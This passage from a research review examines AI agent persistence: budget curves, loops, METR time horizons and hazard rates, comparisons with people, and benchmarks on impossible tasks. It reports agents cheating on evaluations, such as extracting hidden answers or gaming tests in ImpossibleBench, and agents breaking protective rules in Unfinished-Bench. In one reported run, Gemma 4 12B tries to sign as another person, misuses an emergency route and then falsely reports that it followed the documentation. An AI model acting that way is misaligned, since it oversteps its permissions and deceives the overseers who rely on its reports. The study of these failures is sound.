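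Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of the budget each, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. On HealthBench, where a score above the median counted as a solution, the share solved rose from 50% with the long run to 78% with the ten short ones. So the models could produce better medical answers, but found them by starting again rather than continuing. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share rose from 42% to 61%. On the other three benchmarks, where the agent builds something over many steps, the ten short runs gained only 3 to 6 points, and they overtook the long run only when the total budget was close to its limit.

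Newer models tend to gain less from fresh starts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though a dozen problems is weak evidence. Multiple runs also help only if the right answer can be identified. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found that running several attempts in parallel had limited benefit because models often produced a correct solution but didn't choose it.

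*When Agents Slow Down* (September 2026) looks for the point at which an operator should start again. It followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four benchmarks and rated their solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because if ten solutions are compared with one more produced in the same way, the odds are ten to one that the best of the eleven is among the ten.

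All four systems kept improving up to the highest budget, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked early and then shrank. Continuing a session is the better use of tokens while it gains more than 400 points per tenfold increase. Once it gains less, starting a new session is better. An operator can therefore do better by replacing an agent with a new copy even while the agent is still making progress.

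### Loops and giving up

The calculation for repeated attempts includes only those that could succeed where earlier ones failed. If an agent sends the same command fifty times to a system that hasn't changed, that counts as one attempt, even though the agent uses tokens on all fifty.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that loops were common in tests that government institutes from several countries ran together. The security part of the exercise tested two open models, which the report calls E and F. The report appeared in January 2026, so both models date from 2025 or earlier. They worked on 79 fairly easy security tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 professional-level ones from Cybench. The agents had ten attempts at each task, a standard limit of 2.5 million tokens, and a tool for giving up.

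| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs in which the agent gave up | Under 10% | About 40% |
| Failed Cybench runs that reached the token limit | About 81% | 19% |
| Runs with the same call three or more times in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs with stagnant reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |

"Stagnant reasoning" means that two consecutive passages of reasoning had a Jaccard similarity above 75%. This measure divides what two texts share by everything that appears in either.

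On these figures, Model E was the more persistent of the two, but it gained very little from persisting. It solved almost no additional tasks when the testers doubled the limit to 5 million tokens, and both models had passed the point of diminishing returns before 1 million. Run length can also make an agent look persistent when it has tried to stop. In one transcript, the agent wrote on two consecutive turns, in identical words, that it was giving up because the system didn't respond, but the run continued.

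The measures are crude. The report's example of a repeated action is an agent typing "HEAD NORTH" three times, but in a maze those could be three different moves. A model that scanned the Intercode transcripts found loops much more often on hard tasks, so loops may be a result of being stuck rather than the cause. An agent that loops also isn't always the weaker one, since Model E solved somewhat more tasks overall than Model F.

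An agent may also give up for reasons other than a lack of persistence. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file or a dead connection, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode runs and 13% of Model E's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A more capable agent could have worked around most of these faults.

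More variety does not by itself help an agent succeed, because a useful attempt has to be plausible as well as new. The testers raised Model E's temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, from 0.55 to 1.15. On Intercode, the number of different commands it tried rose by 142%, but its average score fell by 39%.

One experiment suggests why some agents repeat their failures. A harness normally adds a failed command to the history together with the error message, so that the model can learn from it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this works by comparing the probability of the failed action before and after the failure:

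G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, failure).

Here π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes action a in context C, and the second term adds the failed action and its error message to that context. If G is positive, the failure made the model less likely to repeat the action. G was negative in all six models that Gumaan tested. When he compared four possible actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When he had the models always write their most likely next words, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and never before it.

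Gumaan next replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that left out whether the call had worked, and 83% of the effect remained. So the models were mainly copying text in their context, and whether that text reported an error made little difference. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help, perhaps because copying doesn't depend on what the text means. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

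Deleting the failed attempt altogether, as Yang's work on retries recommends, made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. Deletion returned the model to the context that had led to the mistake, and it made the same mistake again. This result depends partly on the model always choosing the most likely words, since with some randomness it would sometimes do something else. The models were also tiny, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying weakened as they got larger. The experiment suggests a possible mechanism for loops in leading models, but it doesn't show how often those loops occur.

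### Recovering when a tool fails

Sometimes a tool the agent needs stops working through no fault of the agent. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 database questions and 4,450 functions for answering them. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. The researchers disabled the first useful function the agent tried and gave it an error message with an instruction to try another.

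Accuracy fell sharply for all five models in the main test. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 71.4% to 41.1% and GPT-4o from 60.5% to 38.4%. Three open models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and two from Meta's Llama 3 family, lost 39% to 45% of their original accuracy. Larger models generally scored higher but were no better at recovering. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

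The agents often failed because they couldn't find the alternative. In 53% to 66% of failures, the right function never appeared in their search results. When the researchers showed Qwen 2.5 only the three functions it needed, disabling one barely reduced its accuracy. Successful runs used fewer turns than unsuccessful ones. Hard questions take more turns and are also more likely to end in failure, so Wang and colleagues' suggestion that extra turns don't help doesn't follow from this difference.

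When the researchers left only useless functions, so that no question could be answered, Llama 3.3 often stopped early and Qwen 2.5 usually continued. The more recent experiment with missing tools suggests that newer models still have this weakness.

Seah and colleagues found that agents recovered better from a simpler problem. They removed the tool for running Python programs, but the instructions still listed it and Python was still installed on the machine. Both models soon ran Python through the command line instead, and their success rates fell only slightly. On Intercode, however, Model E used 13 times as many tokens as before, and Model F used 120 times as many. A person who had to work 120 times as long would have given up or asked for the tool back. When an agent has a large budget, its success rate can remain high even when the work goes badly.

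### Drift over long runs

An agent can also lose track of its task even when no tool fails. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It researches products, orders them from suppliers by email, and directs a second agent that stocks the machine and collects the cash. Each job is easy, but a run takes about two thousand messages and can exceed 20 million tokens.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that capable models made a profit in most runs of a benchmark published in February 2025. But every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown", a loop from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the context window filling up, so a shortage of memory doesn't explain them. The results describe the models of early 2025.

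Such sudden failures are easy to mistake for gradual decline. If each agent works well until it collapses, and the collapses happen at different times, average performance falls smoothly even though no agent gets slowly worse. Shorter sessions or a fresh context would help an agent that is deteriorating, but an agent that collapses without warning needs someone to notice and restart it.

Luck may also explain some of the variation. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that language models write the suppliers' replies in *Vending-Bench*, so two runs of the same agent don't face the same market. A successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who work against the agent, but language models still play them.

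In goal drift, an agent keeps working but moves away from the goal it was given. *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026) tested agents that were told to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund and then pressured to pursue something else. Recent models mostly kept to their goal, though earlier ones had drifted under such pressure over long contexts. But when the recent models started from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction.

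The agents in this experiment often treated an earlier departure as a precedent, whereas a person taking over might question it. This is a risk when one model takes over a run from another, or when an agent continues from another agent's notes. How well a model followed the normal ranking of developer instructions above user instructions poorly predicted whether it would resist the precedent.

*Inherited Goal Drift* notes that the inability to hold on to a goal over a long context currently limits what a deceptive agent could do. Holding on to goals for longer would help a deceptive agent as well as an honest one, so an agent that never drifts isn't automatically safer.

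*The Horizon Gap* identifies compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier context with a summary, as another way agents can drift. If the summary loses the goal, the agent will probably fail and the operator will notice. But if it loses a restriction on how to reach the goal, the agent may work just as well as before, or better, and the run would count as a success on a budget curve.

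## Comparing agents and people on the same tasks

People can't be plotted on budget curves, because they don't use tokens. Researchers comparing people with agents have to hold something else constant for both, such as the task, the number of hours or the rules of a game. Most of these comparisons measure skill and persistence together, though the best known, METR's time horizon, mainly measures skill.

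### METR's time horizon

METR times people who solve each task in its collection, then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes a person, the fitted chance of success is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

This is the S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β determines how steeply its success rate falls around that length. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × 4^(−1/β).

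A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how many hours they take people. An agent with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes or work on it for two days. If a new model solves harder tasks at the first attempt, its horizon rises even if it gives up as readily as the old one. Persistence does affect the horizon indirectly, since AISI measured longer horizons when it allowed agents more tokens. In January 2026, METR published a note by Thomas Kwa on the measure's limits and common misinterpretations.

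*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days. Recent estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. The second version of METR's estimates, released in January 2026 with more tasks, raised the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes (METR, 2026). A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

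Rule-breaking has also made horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. An agent that cheats instead of stopping can therefore get a longer horizon, unless the tester notices and counts the run as a failure.

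METR has since changed its tests. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, published in November, also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A long horizon on tasks that a program can check may therefore overstate what an agent can do when success is a matter of judgement.

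### A constant chance of failure

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a sixteen-hour one by working through two eight-hour tasks in a row? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, the agent has to get every step right, and it has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

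S(t) = 2^(−t/T50),

where T50 is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its eight-hour tasks should complete a quarter of its sixteen-hour ones. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. The curve's prediction of the 80% horizon was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, but much too high for later models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5, and the figures for Opus 4.5 come from the same original collection of tasks.

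| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. Opus 4.5 could do many more of the long tasks but still failed about as many of the short ones.

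A single row of this table is weak evidence against a constant hazard. METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so the 27 minutes is also an estimate, and the uncertainty interval around the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty. If the 50% horizon were at the bottom of that interval, a constant hazard would predict an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes, close to the estimated 27. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch across models. The predicted 80% horizon is too long for all four, and in METR's original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, where a constant hazard predicts about three times.

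The choice of curve matters most for very reliable work. Opus 4.5's 99% horizon is about four minutes under a constant hazard, but about seven seconds under METR's curve extended to the same point. Both figures are extrapolations, and METR says in its paper that it has too few tasks to measure horizons at success rates such as 95% with confidence. Time horizons are therefore a poor guide to rare failures, including those that do serious harm. On tasks longer than the 50% horizon, METR's curve predicts higher success rates than a constant hazard does. It gives Opus 4.5 a 39% chance of completing a ten-hour task, compared with 24%.

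OpenAI's data on its own research staff allow a similar check on real work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, groups OpenAI's figures by how long a task would take a person. By autumn 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. If the hazard were constant, success on the longer tasks would be about 21%, the square of 46%. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, where squaring predicts 5% for the longer tasks. Success again falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts.

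Differences between tasks may explain this. In the same report, agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring the training of models, but in only 25% at writing code for the systems that run them. Combining such different tasks makes the curve flatter, even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 24 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 3 hours 25 minutes, for which a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 66 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is only 41 minutes because the agent often fails even fairly short tasks from the half with the one-hour half-life, while its success on long tasks from the other half raises the 50% horizon.

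Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that the length of task its agents could handle in real research at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Slower progress is plausible because real work is messier than a benchmark. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the kinds of tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rate understates how much the agents have improved.

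### Does failure become more likely as a task goes on?

The hazard rate could measure stamina. It should rise during a long task if an agent's work gets worse, and fall if the agent gets used to the task and corrects its mistakes. If people and agents differed in this, we would know which to trust with the later hours of a long job.

Ord noticed such a difference in METR's data. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate should have fallen to 25% at three hours and about 6% at twelve, but it was still above 20% at twelve. He suggested that people might be better at repairing failed steps. He also pointed out that the human curve combines people of different ability. The stronger ones account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the curve flattens even if each person has a constant hazard. An agent's curve describes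 a single model, so it avoids this problem, though it still combines tasks of different difficulty.

Later analyses replaced the constant hazard with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is less than 1, and rises if κ is greater. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, summarises the results. Hamilton fitted a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Read literally, each doubling of task length cuts the hazard by 35% for people and by 7% to 24% for those models. In February 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that the hazard rates of agents decline as a task goes on.

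Zhao objects that neither Hamilton's fits nor METR's curve can support this conclusion. Each task on a curve of success against task length appears at only one length, so the curve compares different tasks. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can reproduce METR's curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is about a tenth. The mismatch in the table therefore rules out one constant hazard shared by all tasks, but it can't show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works.

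Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant or rises during the task. If a task of length t has a constant hazard λ, one run succeeds with probability e^(−λt). Two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard. These two probabilities remain equal when averaged over tasks with different values of λ, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. So if hazards are constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks about as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour successes are more likely than one two-hour success.

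Zhao applied this test to METR's published records of individual runs. For the typical model in the newer collection, two successes on tasks of the same length were about as likely as one success on a task 1.6 times as long. A constant hazard predicts a task twice as long. Zhao also cites a simpler result from Merlet Echavarría that agrees. Requiring four runs to all succeed, instead of one, shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3, whereas a constant hazard would shorten it by a factor of four. Both results suggest that the hazard rises within a task, the opposite of what Ord had concluded nine months earlier.

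However, the evidence for a rising hazard is weak. Zhao tested five leading models in METR's older collection and could reject a constant or falling average hazard for each of them. In the newer collection, he could not reject it for any of ten leading models when he left out tasks whose human times METR had estimated rather than measured. Correlated outcomes from technical causes, such as a shared server fault, would also make the hazard seem to rise. The result also depends on how the curve is fitted. METR's published horizons for GPT-5 imply a β of about 0.8, while Zhao's own fit gives 1.1, and a value above 1 is enough to imply a rising hazard in his model. His paper is a single-author preprint, and he discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation, coding and drafting.

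Even a solid result of this kind might reflect differences between the tasks instead of a change in the agent. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent, for example because its parts interact more. In the data, this would look the same as an agent getting worse as it works. Zhao suggests stopping the same task at several points and running each shortened version many times. Until someone does this for both agents and people, we can't tell from METR's data which of them has more stamina.

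### The same number of hours

Another approach is to give people and agents equal time and compare what they produce. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR set seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making code run faster. They collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and ran agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview on the same problems.

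With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. People seemed to start slowly but gain more from extra time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents do better on long tasks because they don't get tired.

The human figure for 32 hours represents four experts working for eight hours each, because the researchers divided the total time into separate attempts and counted the best. None of the experts had to work a second day on the same problem. The agents' time could also be split into several short runs. At that length, the comparison shows that adding another expert helped more than adding another run of the same agent. One possible reason is that four experts bring different ideas, while copies of a model tend to fail on the same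 problems. The agents did not fall behind for lack of attempts, since they could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts.

These results are too old to describe current agents. Recent models keep improving over much longer runs, at least in AISI's simulated attacks, so a current agent might well outperform the experts at eight hours. It might still gain less than they do from each further attempt.

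In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025), ten professionals, several existing agents and a new agent called ARTEMIS searched a university network of about 8,000 machines for security flaws, with permission. The researchers had built ARTEMIS to hand parts of the work to sub-agents running in parallel. It ran for 16 hours, but they counted only the first ten hours to match the time the professionals spent.

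ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one of the ten professionals. It found nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct. One version cost about $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional tester. Existing agents, including OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals, so the harness made a large difference.

Two of the flaws show how a result like this reflects both persistence and skill. One was on an old server whose web page the professionals' browsers refused to load. ARTEMIS reached the server from the command line and found the flaw. A determined tester could have done the same, so here the agent benefited from trying another way in after the obvious one failed. Most of the professionals found another serious flaw by clicking through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS missed it because it handled such interfaces poorly, and more hours would probably not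 have helped.

The study covers only ten professionals and one network, and comparing only the first ten hours leaves out the period when fatigue would matter most. ARTEMIS can also make more attempts in the same time because it can follow several leads at once, while a professional follows one. Its score therefore reflects parallel work as much as steady work. That difference may not matter to a company testing its network or an attacker trying to get in, but it makes it hard to tell from the result whether the agent keeps going where a person would stop.

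### Staying with a goal too long

Psychologists can measure persistence in the narrow sense more directly. Holton and colleagues (2024) designed a fishing game in which the player fills a net with crabs, octopuses or fish, one kind at a time. Each turn offers a different amount of each animal. Taking more of the same animal adds to the net, but switching to another empties it first. The amounts on offer change gradually and sometimes suddenly, so abandoning a half-full net is often the best choice, but people tend to keep filling it for too long.

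In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) turned the game into text and had five language models each play it 40 times. They measured persistence by how valuable switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player scores zero, one who stays too long scores above zero, and one who switches too readily scores below zero.

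| Player | Persistence bias | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen after leaving a poor goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

The biases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B did not differ significantly from people's. GPT-5 stayed with its goals for longer than people did and filled about two fewer nets. It chose as well as people did when it switched, so its reluctance to switch probably accounts for the lower score. Qwen3 32B filled even fewer nets than GPT-5, partly because it made worse choices when it switched. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, gave up goals too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no row because it hardly ever switched, doing so once in each of ten games and never in the other 30.

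The models in this game ranged from one that abandoned goals too soon to one that almost never abandoned them. People were in between, so agents as a group are neither more nor less persistent than people in this game. Gemini may resemble people simply because the human data were public and could have been in its training data.

The study's main experiment used another game, in which players choose a potion to brew and guess its recipe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, although it got the recipe right on only 7% of turns. People repeated their choice 54% of the time and were right on 40% of turns. The simplest potions have only twelve possible recipes, so anyone who tried them in order would soon find the right one. Many people worked through the ingredients in order, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never did, and its success rate was about what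 guessing would give. It kept its goal without using its failures to narrow the search, much like the agents that keep sending the same failed command.

This may not be a stable trait. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the game's structure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 45% of its turns right. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the potion game through the same kind of web page as the human players and also tended to repeat its choices whether or not they worked. But nobody lost anything from its choices, and neither game had a rule the player could break to win.

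### What each measure isolates

The measures hold different things fixed, so an agent can do better than people on one and worse on another.

| Measure | What the tester holds fixed | Component of persistence it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | The tasks, ranked by human working time | None; it measures mainly the difficulty of tasks that an agent can complete |
| Repeated runs of the same task (Zhao) | The task | Stamina, if difficulty rises in proportion to human time |
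| AISI's budget curves | The tasks and the harness | The gain from more tokens, for agents only |
| Vigilance tests | The signals and the length of the watch | Stamina of attention, mostly in people |
| *RE-Bench* | The problems and total hours | The gain from further time and attempts |
| ARTEMIS study | The network and hours | None alone; it combines skill, stamina and parallel copies |
| Fishing game (Molinaro and colleagues) | The offers and the cost of switching | The choice to continue when stopping would pay better |

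Only the fishing game measures the choice of when to stop separately from skill, but its task is an artificial one involving nets of imaginary crabs. *RE-Bench* and the ARTEMIS study use realistic work, but stopping early is never the right choice in either, because there is always a better score to reach or another flaw to find.

### The same impossible task for both

None of these studies compares professionals and agents on the same impossible tasks, with the same permissions and the same chance to stop. Such a test would give direct evidence on whether an agent is more dangerous than the worker it replaces.

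The participants would be professionals who do this kind of work, such as system administrators, and agents built for it. Everyone would get the same accounts, tools and written rules, on a sealed copy of a real system. The experimenter would tell participants that half of the tasks are impossible, because otherwise their trust in the experimenter would affect how long they continued. A correct report that a task is impossible would earn as much as a solution. Each impossible task would have a forbidden way to meet its goal, such as using a colleague's password from a file that the rules put off limits.

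Testers could use the solvable tasks to estimate the chance of success per attempt and work out a sensible stopping point, as with the unsolvable puzzles. They could then count the attempts each person or agent made past that point.

The testers should count out-of-bounds actions both per attempt and per assignment. If agents and people take these actions equally often per attempt but agents make ten times as many attempts, the extra danger comes from the number of attempts, and limiting attempts would reduce it. If the rate per attempt rises as failures accumulate, the failures are changing the agent's behaviour, and the limit would have to be low. To separate the agent's own tendency to persist from the effect of its harness, the testers could send a randomly chosen half of all participants a message urging them to continue, from the harness for agents and from a manager for people.

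Hiring 60 professionals at $60 an hour for one eight-hour day would cost $28,800 in pay alone, and if none of them broke a rule, the true rate of violations could still be almost 5%. Agents are cheaper to run in large numbers, but a thousand runs of one model provide evidence only about that model and harness, and are not equivalent to testing a thousand different workers. People may follow rules more carefully than they would at work if they know an experimenter is watching, and a model may do the same if it recognises a test. A stronger effect in one group would bias the comparison, so the tasks would have to resemble ordinary work closely enough that neither group behaved as if it were being tested.

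## Why persistent agents break rules on tasks they cannot finish

Several studies have given agents tasks that they can finish only by breaking a rule, and persistent agents usually break more rules on these tasks. They may have more chances to do so because they are slower to stop, or the pressure to finish may also make them more likely to break a rule at each chance. No study has yet tested both people and agents on such tasks.

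### A model of stopping and overstepping

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how persistence could lead to violations by itself. Suppose an agent is working on an impossible task. Each time a permitted attempt fails, it stops with probability s, takes an out-of-bounds action with probability q, or tries again within the rules. Trying again only leads to another failure, so the agent must eventually either stop or break a rule. The chance that it breaks a rule is

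q + (1 − s − q)q + (1 − s − q)²q + … = q/(q + s).

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of breaking a rule after each failure. If it also has a 50% chance of stopping after each failure, its chance of eventually breaking a rule is 3.8%. If its chance of stopping is only 5%, the risk rises to 28.6%, because it goes through about 14 failures on average instead of two. A harness that ended the run at the tenth failure would cut the 28.6% to 14.7%.

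If an agent has a chance q of breaking a rule and a chance s of stopping at each step of a task it can't finish, the odds that it breaks a rule before it stops are q to s. Halving s therefore has the same effect on the odds as doubling q, so a violation rate alone can't show whether an agent is slow to stop or quick to break rules. People probably become more likely to stop as they tire or conclude that the task is impossible, which gives them some protection that a tireless agent lacks. But they may also be more or less likely than agents to break a rule at each step.

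An experiment on programming tasks fits the model. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered each program's tests to contradict its specification and instructed agents to follow the specification, so they could pass the tests only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, but on only 9% when it could end the run by flagging the task for a person. The same option cut o3's rate from 49% to 12% but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Being able to stop this way should raise s, but the offer may also have lowered q by alerting the agents that the tests could be wrong. All three AI models date from 2025.

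### Unfinished-Bench

*Unfinished-Bench*, published in November 2026, is the largest experiment on persistence and rule-breaking. It has 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations, including a payments company, a health system and a university. In each, a user gives the agent an ordinary office task and leaves. A rule protects something involved in the task, such as a payment that still needs a signature, records under a legal hold, or a program that another team is running. The agent can't finish the task without breaking the rule. The people who could approve an exception are away, and the agent can't send requests to colleagues, so it can comply only by doing part of the task, stopping and reporting back. In many scenarios, the tools also offer an emergency option, but the written conditions for using it aren't met.

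Each scenario has three versions. In the first, the rule is in an internal document that the task points to, and in the second, the user states it in the instructions. The user has no authority to lift the rule in either version. The third version has no rule and permits the action, which shows whether an agent that complies with the rule would avoid the action even when it is allowed.

Lee and colleagues, who also built this benchmark, made agents persistent much as they did in their other experiment, by instructing them to see the job through and re-prompting them up to six times. Each re-prompt included a notice that it didn't come from the user. They also kept the harness's standard instructions to complete tasks, which they removed from the runs without persistence. Twelve open models completed 13,968 runs in total. A program scored each run by checking the tool logs and the final state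 of the server for changes to the protected item, so nothing the agents wrote affected the score.

On average across the models, persistence raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% for rules in documents and from 4.7% to 8.5% for rules the user stated. With persistence, the rate for document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The table gives each rate without persistence and then with it.

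| Model | Violations of document rules (%) | Violations of user-stated rules (%) | Median tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9 → 89.7 | 12.9 → 15.5 | 14 → 23 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59.8 → 82.0 | 12.4 → 11.9 | 16.5 → 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 → 80.9 | 1.5 → 12.4 | 15 → 30 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.9 → 79.9 | 17.0 → 23.2 | 14 → 21 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 60.3 → 76.3 | 5.2 → 14.9 | 34 → 53 |
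| Gemma 4 12B | 50.0 → 72.2 | 5.2 → 12.4 | 17 → 24.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7 → 14.4 | 0.5 → 1.5 | 31 → 56.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 6.2 → 13.9 | 1.5 → 7.2 | 18 → 41 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.1 → 6.7 | 0.0 → 0.5 | 21 → 48.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2.6 → 5.2 | 0.5 → 2.1 | 23 → 43 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1 → 1.5 | 0.0 → 1.0 | 31 → 51 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 30 → 65 |

Violation rates rose in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and the rise was statistically significant in 14. Across all models, the median number of tool calls per run rose by 86%, from 22 to 41, while the number of runs with a violation rose by 41%. Persistent agents were therefore more likely to break a rule on a given assignment, but probably didn't break rules more often per action. The per-action comparison is rough because each run counts as at most one violation.

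Where the rule appeared mattered more than persistence. With or without persistence, every model broke rules stated in documents more often than rules stated by the user. Lee and colleagues point out that developers train models to put the user's instructions above text in documents and tool results. This protects an agent from malicious text planted by outsiders. But when the document is the employer's own safety policy, the same ranking puts the user's request above the policy.

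The harness could also have contributed to this gap. It summarised the history of long runs but kept the first message, so a rule stated by the user always survived, while a rule from a document might not. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because summaries were probably rare. Even in persistent runs, the median number of input tokens works out at about 23,000 per model call.

### What the agents knew and what they reported

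Agents rarely broke a rule because they had missed it. In 98.3% of the 1,016 document-rule violations with persistence, the relevant section had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read a sample of transcripts from tasks where an agent broke the rule only with persistence. It found that in 87 of the 98 document-rule violations in that sample, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting.

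In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to make a research grant payment that needed two signatures but had only one. When the normal route failed, the agent tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, but the tool rejected the attempt. The agent then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second re-prompt, it noted that the emergency route was only for payments that a bank had returned, but used it anyway. In its final report, it said it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the same rule, the model refused to make the payment throughout all six re-prompts.

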